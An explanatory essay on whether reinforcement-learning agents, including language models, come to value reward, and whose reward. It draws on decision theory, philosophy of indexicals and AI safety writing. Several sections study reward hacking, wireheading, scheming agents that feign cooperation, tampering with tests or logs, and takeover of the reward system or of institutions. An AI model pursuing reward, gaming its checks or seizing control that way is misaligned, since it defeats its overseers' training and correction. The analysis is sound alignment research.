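# Reward as a Goal: Whose Reward Would a Reinforcement Learning Agent Value?

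## Reward, training and goals about oneself

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by scoring what they do. The training process assigns a number, called the reward, to a system's behaviour, then adjusts the system so that behaviour that earns a high reward becomes more likely. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots and, more recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

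An agent might come out of such training as a reward-seeker, valuing reward for its own sake, much as a pupil may come to care more about marks than about the subject. A reward-seeker may want to receive high reward itself (an own-reward agent), may want there to be much reward, whoever receives it (an any-reward agent), or may want a certain memory location to hold a high number (a register agent). These three goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary training, but to different behaviour when the agent can alter its reward signal, when copies of it exist, or when something threatens the source of its reward.

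### The loop and the return

In the textbook picture, time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r_t, a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Since an action may pay off only much later, designers judge it by its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

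G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + ...

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a robot that receives nothing for two steps and then a reward of 10 has a return, or discounted sum of rewards, of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 from its first step. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx defines an ideal reinforcement learning agent as one that maximises expected return.

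Such an agent typically keeps a value function, an estimate V(s) of the reward still to come from each state s. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way of improving the estimate. In a simple version, without discounting, the agent moves from s to a new state s′, receives r, and computes an error:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

It then adds the error to V(s). Suppose the agent valued s at 5, received a reward of 1 and moved to a state that it values at 6. The error is 2, so the new value of s is 7. Working programs usually add only a fraction of the error. The agent receives the reward as an input, alongside the observation, and uses it in its own calculation. The same is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which picks the action with the highest expected total reward and which no real computer could run. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, says that AIXI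 is explicitly a reward-maximiser, but doubts that anything real training produces approaches AIXI in the limit.

### How reward reaches a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training changes. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. Many then fine-tune it by reinforcement. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this as using policy gradient algorithms to maximise a reward function, which may itself be learned.

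One round of this goes as follows. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, or works through a longer task with tools. A grader then assigns the result a number R. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests on the model's code, or a second network that has learned to predict human ratings. The training software stores R, reads it back, and shifts the weights θ by an amount proportional to

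(R − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | h)

The term π_θ(a | h) is the probability the model assigns to action a after the text h. The gradient ∇_θ of its logarithm gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. The baseline b is a reference reward, for instance the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers more probable if they score above b and less probable if they score below it.

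Suppose the model attempts one sum four times and the grader assigns 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the two correct answers get a factor of +0.5 in the update and the two wrong ones get −0.5. If all four had been wrong, every factor would have been zero and the weights would not have changed. Razin and colleagues prove a more general result: the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of the reward under the model is small, even if the expected reward is far from the best attainable. Policy gradients therefore depend on differences in reward among things the model already sometimes does.

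The reward channel is the physical and computational path from behaviour, through grading, to the number that the training software records and uses. A register is a memory location that holds this number.

In the formula, R multiplies the update but does not appear in h, the text that the model reads. R is computed after the model has finished acting. When the model next runs, its weights are slightly different, and its input normally doesn't mention the score. So a language model in training normally does not observe its reward, whereas the agents of classical theory observe theirs at every step. A coding model may see evidence about its reward, in the output of the same tests that will later determine it, and a developer could report an old score to a model by pasting it into a new prompt. The update would run the same way if the model saw neither.

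A language model that aimed at reward would thus be aiming at something it knows mostly by description, from texts about machine learning or from regularities in its tasks. Reward can be described in more than one way. In a forum comment, Meinke leaves open how a reward-seeking model would conceive of reward, and lists three questions it might try to answer: what the grader wants, what will update its weights, and what number a particular memory location represents.

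### The reward function and the agent's goal

The reward function is a rule the designers use to assign numbers to behaviour. An agent's goal is the outcome it plans towards and uses to choose between courses of action. The formulas above do not require the two to coincide.

Turner imagines a person who rewards an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that got the rubbish into the bin, which may concern rubbish and bins and have nothing to do with the button. Turner therefore uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A diner who met this definition would choose the reward signal that normally comes with pizza over the pizza itself. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

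Turner expects that training will not generally make reward an agent's main goal, and limits the claim to policy-gradient methods in which the agent learns no separate model of its environment. Whether or not Turner is right, the pizza test only distinguishes reward-seekers from agents that care about the task, but not between kinds of reward-seeker. An own-reward agent, an any-reward agent and a register agent would all leave the pizza, provided that the signal counts as reward and ends up in the right register.

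### Which "it" receives the reward

Any claim about an agent's own reward assumes some answer to what the agent is. Several units are easy to confuse. An action is the smallest unit of output, which for a language model is a single token. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward in training. It may be a single reply, a whole conversation or several conversations, depending on what the developer scores together. An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances with the same weights can run at once, each handling a different conversation.

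The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes the notions of identity that follow from these units and expresses each as a condition on two actions.

| Sense of "same AI" | Two actions belong to the same AI if |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | the models behind them descend from one pretraining run, whatever fine-tuning came later |
| Parameters | exactly the same weights produced both |
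| Context | both draw on the same text in the model's input |
| Activations | both lie downstream of the same internal computations |
| Memory | the processes behind them have access to the same store of notes |
| Reward | the training process gives both the same reward |
| Role in training | both come from one recognisable class of situations with one kind of incentive |

These conditions often hold together, so speaking loosely of "the AI" usually does little harm, but some can hold without the others. Suppose one model plays the red, blue and green players of a game within a single text, and training adjusts each player's moves by that player's score alone. The players share weights and activations, yet training gives red no direct incentive to help green. Models from two rival companies could just as easily take turns in a conversation while a single score trained both, so that two sets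 of weights shared one reward. Or two instances of one model could each solve half of a mathematics problem and receive a joint score, even though their contexts had nothing in common.

Parallel episodes in an ordinary training run use the same reward function, but each receives its own reward. That reward is not used to compute the policy gradient for another episode.

The conditions in the table are all facts about how developers built and trained the system. A comment on the post adds a different kind of condition, "revealed identity", which is whether an AI thinks of another as itself and whether the two cooperate roughly as one would with oneself. This depends on the agent's dispositions, which the training set-up may not determine. So even if an agent values its own reward, we would still need to know whether it counts only reward up to the end of the episode as its own, or also the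 reward of every instance with the same weights.

### The shopper and the two gods

Wanting reward for oneself differs from wanting reward for a particular system, even when that system happens to be oneself. Philosophers worked out this difference mostly for beliefs, and two papers from 1979 are central to that work.

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had believed from the start, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief, "I am making a mess", made him stop and deal with the sack in his own cart.

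Words like "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, which means their reference shifts with the speaker, place and time. Perry argues that no other expression can replace "I" in the explanation of why he stopped. The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and stating that second belief requires "I" again. A longer description doesn't work either. He might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop. His belief that the bearded philosopher was making a mess would then be false, while his belief that he himself was making a mess would be true. "Now" is just as hard to replace, since a professor who has known all along that a meeting starts at noon gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

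Even a complete account of the supermarket need not have told Perry what he was missing, as an example in Lewis's (1979) *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* shows. Two gods inhabit a world and know every truth about what that world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned a new fact about the world. Lewis calls attitudes about oneself, such as this god's new knowledge, de se, and distinguishes them from de dicto attitudes, which concern only how the world is.

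He then extends the case to desire, which is what matters for goals. In this version, the gods survey their world and find it very good, so they want exactly this world and no other. Their desires about the world are complete, but neither cares much which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a further desire that was not about what the world is like.

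Lewis also compares a crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. An any-reward agent is like the crusader because it wants the world to contain a lot of reward. An own-reward agent is like the snob because, however much reward the world contains, the agent would still want to know where in that world it is.

### Centred worlds

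Possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be, are too coarse to express goals about oneself. W. V. Quine considered a cat that is fleeing a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If a world contains one such cat safe on a roof and another, just like it, in a dog's jaws, whether the cat wants that world depends on which cat it is. Quine suggested using centred worlds, each a world with a marked point in space and time, but did not adopt the idea in the end. Lewis notes that one may mark an inhabitant instead.

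The mark must also pick out a time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he will lie awake all night on a certain date but still wonders, at 3:49, what time it is. On Lewis's account, as Schwarz summarizes it, the contents of belief are ways things might be for an individual at a time. A centred world can therefore be written as a triple (w, i, t), where w is a world, i is a marked individual and t is a marked time.

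Decision theory needs very little change to accommodate this. An agent still weighs utilities by probabilities, but both now attach to centred worlds. Lewis gives an example in which the change makes a practical difference. Two amnesiacs are lost, one in a library at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other in the Widener library, where it is up. A man knows that he is one of them but not which. The same world, in which both go down, is good for him if he is the Stanford amnesiac and bad for him if he is the other.

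Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever dispute that action requires indexical thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* discusses their 2013 challenge. They explain why François ducks by citing only that François is about to be shot, that he wants François not to be shot, and that he believes ducking will save François. The usual reply is that a bystander, Anais, can share these attitudes and run for help instead, so something else must distinguish the two, namely that François takes himself to be François. Cappelen and Dever answer that only François can perform the action "François ducks". Dilip Ninan objects that both can perform the action of ducking. This dispute matters little for sorting goals, because a goal that used a name instead of "I" would still be about one recipient's reward rather than everyone's.

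### Three value functions

Let r(w, j, s) be the reward that recipient j receives at time s in world w, and let m(w, x, s) be the number stored at memory location x at that time. The three kinds of reward-seeker assign the following utilities to a centred world (w, i, t):

- Own reward: U_own(w, i, t) = Σ_(s ≥ t) r(w, i, s)
- Any reward: U_any(w, i, t) = Σ_j Σ_s r(w, j, s)
- Register: U_reg(w, i, t) = Σ_s m(w, x, s)

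U_own sums the marked agent's rewards from the marked time onwards. U_any sums the rewards of all recipients at all times. U_reg sums the values stored at x, and for an agent that cares about a kind of location, the sum would also include every location of that kind. The formulas cover a finite period and leave out discounting. Discounting would weight each term by γ^(s−t), as in the return, and make all three utilities depend on the marked time.

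As currently defined, only U_own depends on i and t. Suppose a world has two instances, A and B, where A receives a reward of 1, B receives 0, and x is the register for A's reward. Moving the mark from A to B lowers U_own from 1 to 0 but leaves U_any and U_reg at 1. Like the contented gods, an any-reward agent or a register agent that knew everything about the world would have no reason, based on its final goal, to care which instance it was.

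Now take training in its simplest form, with one agent i, one grader and one intact register x. Nobody else receives reward, so the sum over j has a single term. The register records each reward correctly, so m(w, x, s) = r(w, i, s) at every time s. Write K for the reward that i received before t. Then

U_any = U_reg = U_own + K

Nothing the agent does at t can change K. Adding the same constant to every option's expected utility doesn't change the order of the options, so the three agents rank all their actions the same way.

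The proof also holds if there are other recipients, as long as the agent's choice does not affect what they receive, because their total is then another constant. A training run with thousands of parallel episodes comes close to this, at least for an agent that ignores how the update to its weights will change later episodes. The proof's conditions must hold for every action available to the agent, including those it never takes. If an available action would overwrite x or move reward from i to another recipient, the equation fails for that action, and the three rankings can differ.

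## Whether training produces agents that value reward

The three value functions describe real agents only if training sometimes produces an agent that values reward. Researchers disagree about how often it does.

### Reward as a reinforcer

Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* starts from how reward changes a learner. In Turner's example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, thinking that the evening will be fun, that the shop is nearby and that it is time to get out a wallet. The first bite triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which earlier steps to strengthen, then makes those thoughts more likely on similar evenings. If the diner wasn't thinking about reward, there was no such thought to strengthen. If the diner had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would be strengthened too,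 and enough evenings like that could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake.

The AI that earns a button press for binning rubbish resembles the first diner. If it later works out that the button causes the updates to its weights, it can predict that pressing the button itself would make it press the button more often in future. But it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training hasn't strengthened any motive to do so. If it wants rubbish in bins, it also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press the button instead of collecting rubbish. Turner thinks agents with most other goals would avoid the button for the same reason.

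Turner argues that agents need not end up wanting reward just because training selects for agents that get a lot of it. By the same reasoning, humans would want inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of an organism's genes through itself and its relatives), because evolution selected for it, but humans mostly want other things. Selection for reward is also selection for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training favours reaching red things just as strongly as getting reward.

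Theorems also show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. A very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually raise the value of setting off to get it. But the theorems hold only under conditions that no real-world agent meets. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. And if an agent never tries tampering with its reward, it doesn't receive the reinforcement that would make tampering attractive.

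None of this rules out some desire for reward. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to value reward weakly, as many people seem to. The post had a wider scope until September 2023, when Turner restricted it to agents without a learned model of their environment.

Turner's second revision matters more for language models. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think "if I put the rubbish away, I will get reward" any more than an agent in a blue room would think "if I put the rubbish away, the wall will be blue". In 2025 Turner conceded that this argument overlooked pretraining. A model pretrained on text about reinforcement learning can have thoughts about reward from the first step of fine-tuning, and training on human ratings may well strengthen those thoughts. This removes one of Turner's reasons for doubting that language models become reward-seekers, but the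 arguments about selection and exploration still apply.

### Knowing about reward without wanting it

Model-based agents, which Turner's restricted claim leaves out, seem better candidates for reward-seeking, because they predict reward and plan with the prediction. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built along the lines of the human brain might behave, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even they generally do not try to maximise the reward signal. (Wireheading is raising that signal by interfering with how it is produced or transmitted.)

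Byrnes considers agents that learn a model of the world and a value function, and choose the plan that the value function rates highest. They can't use the true reward function to evaluate imagined outcomes, and learn about it only from the rewards they receive. So when choosing, they rely on their learned estimate, which may attach value to food, friendship or finished work.

Byrnes compares the arrangement to a planner and a little demon that keeps editing her desires. The demon stands for a learning rule such as the temporal-difference update. If the planner rates an outcome at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the value she places on whatever she was thinking about. It doesn't understand the world or what her desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb. Together they form a system that tends towards higher reward, but the planner, who does all the thinking ahead,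 wants whatever the demon's edits have made her want.

She may find out about the demon and the reward function without coming to want reward. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating sweets is rewarding and discovers years later that certain brain signals predict the same reward. If the child already values a sweet at 5 and gets a reward of 5, the temporal-difference error is zero, so there is no edit and the newly discovered signals gain no appeal. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Timing also makes her less likely to want reward, because credit tends to go to things that come slightly before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late.

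These are tendencies, and sometimes the agent will be thinking about reward when an unexpected reward arrives. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong drive, wanting only reward. He thinks nearly all humans have at most the weak drive, and expects much the same of agents that learn this way, because credit also goes to many other concepts.

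Byrnes also describes conditions in which something close to the strong drive would develop. In *Reward button alignment*, he imagines programmers who connect the reward function to a button on a wall. He expects a brain-like agent to end up wanting someone to press the button if it can see the presses, has experienced a few, and has no stronger motivation. Telling the agent about the button would not be enough, just as people get addicted by taking drugs, not by hearing about them. A visible press comes just before every reward, so the agent's learning process credits the press. If the programmers instead hid the button and rewarded the agent after it sent a good email, the agent would come to find sending good emails satisfying.

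A commenter objects that human addicts often want to be rid of their craving, so a cleverer agent might remove its desire for the button. Byrnes replies that addicts have many other drives that compete with the drug, while in his recipe the programmers switch off the agent's other drives first. The example therefore depends on the agent having no competing drives. Even then, the agent's goal is for the button to be pressed, which happens one step before the reward.

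Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about where training leads. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he considers reward functions that depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and its effects, as almost all those in use do. With such a function, penalizing an agent for lying has the same effect on its training as penalizing it for getting caught lying. He expects these functions eventually to produce agents that pretend to cooperate, and he extends the argument to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. But an agent could learn to avoid getting caught without valuing reward, so the argument is a reason to think dangerous goals are more likely, but not that reward is the most likely of them.

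### Reward and desire in philosophy

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder separates reward from the object of desire in a different way. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he proposes that to desire something for its own sake is, roughly, to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. When a mother wants her son to be well, the thought that he is well contributes to a learning signal in her brain. The signal is part of what makes this a desire, but she desires her son's well-being, not the signal. She would desire the signal only if her reward system also treated receiving it as a reward.

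In Schroeder's theory, an agent doesn't necessarily desire reward just because a reward system shapes all its desires. However, the theory is hard to apply to a language model. The parent's own thoughts about her son drive her learning signal, but a separate grader scores a language model's answers during training, so it's unclear whether the model has a reward system of its own in the theory's sense. The theory supports the distinction between reward and what an agent wants, but does not predict what a trained model will want.

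### The case for reward-seeking

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives a simple argument that training pushes agents towards valuing reinforcement. For an agent that understands its situation well enough, the best way to get reinforced is to try to get reinforced. If the agent is trying to do anything else, it will lose some score at some point in training, and training will shift it towards caring more about reinforcement.

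Alex Mallen's behavioural selection model makes it possible to say which other goals this argument supports. Mallen restates the model in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by an AI safety research organisation. It treats motivations as competitors. A motivation is fit to the extent that the actions it recommends in training help it to influence the model's behaviour in deployment, when people put the model to work. A causal graph links the one to the other. In simplified form, it runs:

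actions → grader's score → reward → return → influence in deployment → later consequences

Training strengthens actions according to their return, and the strengthened patterns shape the deployed model. Mallen uses the graph to identify three main families of motivation that could each produce nearly the fittest possible behaviour.

Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or something shortly before it in the graph, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after that influence. A schemer might do well in training so that it can later carry out a plan for the world decades from now. The third family, which Mallen calls kludges, consists of mixtures of narrower drives. A coding model might like tidy programs, want to follow instructions and dislike error messages, and these drives might together earn as much reward as a deliberate effort to get it.

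Since all three families behave almost identically in training, the rewards alone don't determine which one emerges. Mallen calls the other factors implicit priors, meaning how readily the training process arrives at a motivation and keeps it. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have a single goal that applies to every task, so each task can reinforce the same pattern of thought, whereas a poetry exercise doesn't reinforce a liking for tidy programs. Pressure towards simpler solutions may also help fitness-seekers and schemers emerge.

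Besides trying to perform well in training, schemers need to keep in mind that performing well serves a long-term goal, and that they should stop if it no longer does. If that second thought never affects behaviour during training, nothing maintains it, and it may fade. That could leave an agent that simply wants to do well in training.

Reasoning about what will score well could start out rare and still be strengthened more than any task-specific habit, because it applies to every kind of task. As a rough calculation, suppose training covers N kinds of task and the agent has n early successes on each. A fraction p of these successes come from such reasoning, and the rest come from a habit that helps only with that kind of task. If each success strengthens whatever produced it by one unit, the reasoning gains pnN units and each habit gains (1 − p)n. The reasoning gains more than any one habit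 when N exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 99 if p = 1/100 and 999 if p = 1/1,000.

The count assumes that reasoning about scores carries over fully from one task to the next. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough diversity in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however unlikely it is at first. The boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot of starting probability against diversity. Neither calculation gives the starting probability for a real model. Turner also allows that a curriculum of mazes and sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward in every task, while strengthening each specialised skill only in its own setting. But Turner adds that the curriculum selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

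The simplicity of the goal may also be a weaker reason than it seems to expect training to produce reward-seeking agents. An agent that aims to score well must still learn how to solve a maze and write a sonnet, so the goal may spare it very little learning. Reward-seeking should help most where different graders reward different things and the agent can work out from the context what the current grader rewards.

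Even if the argument for a single goal succeeds, the goal need not be reward. Mallen says that reward-seekers are not particularly privileged among fitness-seekers. An agent might want a high value in the literal reward variable. It might instead want to do what the grader would score highly, to perform well by the training criteria, or to be the model that people deploy. Agents might also differ in whether they care about a whole episode or a single action. Mallen expects real motivations to be less clear-cut than any of these. As long as the grader's score and the recorded reward agree, training does not favor wanting one over the other. An agent that wanted a good score from the grader and didn't care about the recorded reward would be a fitness-seeker but, strictly, not a reward-seeker.

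### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is partly about whether the agent has a concept of reward while training is still shaping its motives. Turner's rubbish-collecting AI learns about the button only after it already cares about rubbish. Kokotajlo assumes an agent that understands its situation and so could pursue reinforcement deliberately. Turner's 2025 concession largely resolves this part of the disagreement for language models.

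A model that has the concept of reward will come to value it only if training also reinforces acting on that concept. Policy gradients respond only to differences in reward, so training reinforces thinking about the grader only if doing so leads to higher scores than the model's other attempts at the same prompt. Early in training, it may do so simply because most other attempts fail. Later, when the model's ordinary habits also succeed, thinking about the grader has an advantage only in cases where those habits earn less reward, for example when the grader scores a flattering answer above a correct one.

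Kokotajlo says that such cases may be rare and that training lasts for a finite number of steps. Suppose the grader makes a mistake in one task in 1,000, and thinking about the grader earns an extra point only in those tasks. The average advantage is then 0.001 points per task, which favours reward-seeking, but perhaps too weakly to make much difference before training ends. Exploiting those mistakes also would not show that a model valued reward, because it might only have learned a trick that works on faulty tests.

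The biggest disagreement is about whether rival motivations earn equal reward in training. Kokotajlo gives the example of a small neural network that researchers trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the top-right corner. Going to the corner and then looking for cheese had earned as much reward in training as looking for cheese all along, so the reward did not favor either, and something about the network made going to the corner easier to learn. This is good evidence that a network can learn a proxy when the proxy earns as much reward in training as the intended goal. It is weak evidence about which proxy a large language model would learn most easily, which might be reward itself if the model was trained on text about reward.

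Inoculation prompting is one way to help other motivations compete with reward-seeking. Developers tell the model during training that it may exploit a flaw in the tests, so a model that simply follows instructions also exploits it and loses no reward. Mallen accepts that this can make well-meant motivations fit training almost as well as possible, which reduces the advantage of reward-seeking.

Humans are the only generally intelligent learners anyone can inspect, and their case mostly supports the sceptics. Dopamine and other processes reinforce people's behaviour throughout their lives, yet most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement. Kokotajlo counts drug addicts and people who consciously put their own happiness first as the nearest exceptions. But language models, unlike people at birth, have already read many texts about how their training works when their fine-tuning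 begins.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, a hypothetical AI system able to do the work of a research engineer. For reinforcement, Kokotajlo gave 50%, Thomas 5% and Eli 20%. For proxies and generally useful aims such as acquiring resources, they gave 50%, 80% and 50% respectively. An agent can have several prominent goals, so the figures need not add up to 100%. The estimates for reinforcement differ by a factor of ten, even among people working on the same scenario. The reinforcement category also includes agents that want to score highly on the training metric, so an estimate for agents that value reward itself should be no higher, and probably lower.

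## Valuing the reward one receives oneself

If training does produce an agent that values reward, there is a good argument that the agent would value its own reward. Training reinforces the actions in an episode according to that episode's reward, so an agent that wants only the reward for its current episode never has to choose between pursuing its goal and earning reinforcement.

Any-reward agents and register agents sometimes have to choose between what they value and the reward of their own episode. Suppose an action lowers the score of the agent's own episode by 1 point and raises that of an unrelated episode by 10. An any-reward agent takes the action because the total rises by 9. The update then makes the action less likely, because it lowered the score of the episode it was taken in. The 10 points reinforce whatever the agent was doing in the other episode. A register agent likewise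 loses reward if it spends effort raising a number that the training software doesn't use. An own-reward agent does neither, so it scores higher.

When no such opportunities come up, all three agents earn the same reward, so the argument shows at most that an own-reward agent is never at a disadvantage. It can be at a disadvantage when reward and reinforcement differ. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen points out that some training algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no more reinforcement. As a simplified example, suppose that one success can strengthen an action by at most 1 unit, and that an agent can choose between a certain return of 1 and a 20% chance of a return of 10. The gamble has the higher expected return (2 against 1) but the lower expected reinforcement (0.2 against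 1). An agent that maximised its own return would gamble, and training would on average reinforce it less than an agent that took the certain return.

The baseline in the update has a similar effect. Suppose four attempts at one problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0. If one correct attempt could spoil the other, its own reward would still be 1, but the average would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so its factor (reward minus average) would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Mallen therefore lists agents that want to outscore rival attempts as a separate possibility. Wanting high reward for oneself is close to what training reinforces, but not identical to it.

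### Reward as an input and reward as an update

An agent can receive reward in two senses. AIXI receives it as an input and has no trained weights for the reward to adjust. A language model normally receives reward only in the sense that the training software uses it to adjust the weights that produced the action.

The two senses lead to different choices when an agent sees a score that developers never use for training. Suppose a coding agent's screen shows how many visible tests its program passes, while the training software takes the reward from a hidden set of tests. The agent can write a program that passes 10 visible tests and 2 hidden ones, or one that passes 4 visible tests and 7 hidden ones. An agent that wants only its own reward would write the first program if it wants reward as an input and takes the number on the screen to be its reward, and the second if it wants the reward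 that will update its weights.

In this case training favours the agent that cares about the update. If the visible and hidden scores always agreed, the two agents would behave alike, so training would reinforce them equally. Mallen describes a related case in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. An agent may want a high number in the log files. If it edits the logs without changing the reward used for learning, training doesn't reinforce the edit. But if it can't edit the logs, its best option is to pass the tests. That raises both the logged number and the reward, so training strengthens its interest in the logs. How well training removes a mistaken idea of reward therefore depends partly on what the agent can do.

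*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) groups agents with these different targets as "reward-on-the-episode seekers". These agents understand how the reward channel works and want to do well by some part of it for its own sake. They resemble an engineer who wants good performance reviews, rather than one who wants to make good widgets or get the pay rise that a good review brings. During training, doing well by one part of the channel usually means doing well by the others, but Carlsmith accepts that these agents could behave very differently outside training, depending on which part they care about.

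The argument that a model's own reward is the goal best suited to training depends on using "reward" in the update sense. But reward in the input sense may be easier for a model to learn, because the model reads test results and praise from users but does not see the update. No theoretical argument settles which of the two a real model would come to value.

### One action or one episode

It also matters how much of its activity an agent counts as its own. An agent acting at time t might want a high value of any of these:

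- the return on this action, G_t
- the reward for this episode, R_e
- the total reward for all episodes run on these weights, Σ_e R_e

Mallen describes the difference in terms of allies. For an agent that cares about the episode, all actions that share the reward work towards the same end. An agent that cares only about the return on the current action can't count even its own next action as an ally.

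Developers of language models usually assign a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, R_e, so the action-level and episode-level agents behave identically. Discounting multiplies the return by γ^(T−t), where T is the time of the reward. If T is fixed, this doesn't change which option ranks highest.

Giving several rewards at different times doesn't separate the two agents either. With ordinary discounting, the episode's total, measured from its start, is

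rewards already given + γ^t G_t

Nothing the agent does at t can change the rewards already given, so maximising total reward and maximising G_t lead to the same choice. At each step, the agent can safely leave its next choice until the next step.

Episode-level and action-level agents behave differently when training scores different actions by conflicting standards. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) can do this by design, because it optimises each action against a person's judgement of whether that action is good. Filan (2025) discusses the method with David Lindner of Google DeepMind as a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Suppose an agent could use its first action to plant a flaw in some tests and its second to exploit the flaw. Planting it lowers the first action's score from 3 to 2 and raises the second's from 3 to 6. The total rises from 6 to 8, so an episode-level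 agent plants the flaw. An action-level agent doesn't, because planting the flaw would lower the score for that action.

MONA gives action-level agents an advantage over episode-level ones, though Mallen notes that it may instead produce a mixture of narrower drives. If it did produce an action-level agent, developers could stop using approval scores when the agent does real work, and tell it so. Every action's return would then again equal the reward at the end of the episode, and the agent would be as useful as an episode-level one. It might also be safer, since seizing power would take many actions, and at each one the agent would care only about that action's return.

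Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring. Suppose earlier actions help later ones gain control of the reward system. There is then no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions, just as a stranded traveller who promises to pay for a lift has no selfish reason to pay after arriving. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. But whoever controls the reward system can hand out reward while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill towards those who helped might be enough for the plan to work.

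Developers could also create action-level agents by accident, since the limits on updates apply to each action separately and can make different actions' incentives conflict slightly. However, an action in a language model may be a single token, which leaves very little computation for working out what would benefit that token. Mallen thinks this makes the action-level goal somewhat less plausible, although an agent could do most of the reasoning once and reuse the result.

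### Finding the edge of an episode

An episode-level agent's ambitions depend on how long it thinks its episode is. An agent that expects its reward as soon as it finishes one programming task has little time for a larger scheme. An agent that regards months of deployment as a single episode has much more time, and Mallen considers a takeover of human institutions a more plausible route to high reward in that case.

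The unit that developers call an episode may not be the one that matters in training. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an “episode”* distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised one. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pushes an agent to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because later consequences have no effect on the updates, and it may be far shorter.

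In Carlsmith's example, each day's agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Even if developers call each day an episode, whether training favours taking the 1 point depends on the algorithm.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a dilemma of this kind on very simple agents. Each agent in effect played against its own past self, with these rewards:

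| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learning rule ignored all later rewards. REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, then learned to defect, as its designers would expect.

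Two other methods sometimes learned to cooperate. Population-based training trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations it often produced cooperation, partly because it compared learners over several steps, long enough for a learner to benefit from its own earlier cooperation. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. While an agent mostly cooperated, cooperation tended to follow cooperation and earn 0, and while it mostly defected, defection tended to follow defection and earn −0.5. The estimates therefore mixed up the effect of the present action with the benefit of earlier cooperation.

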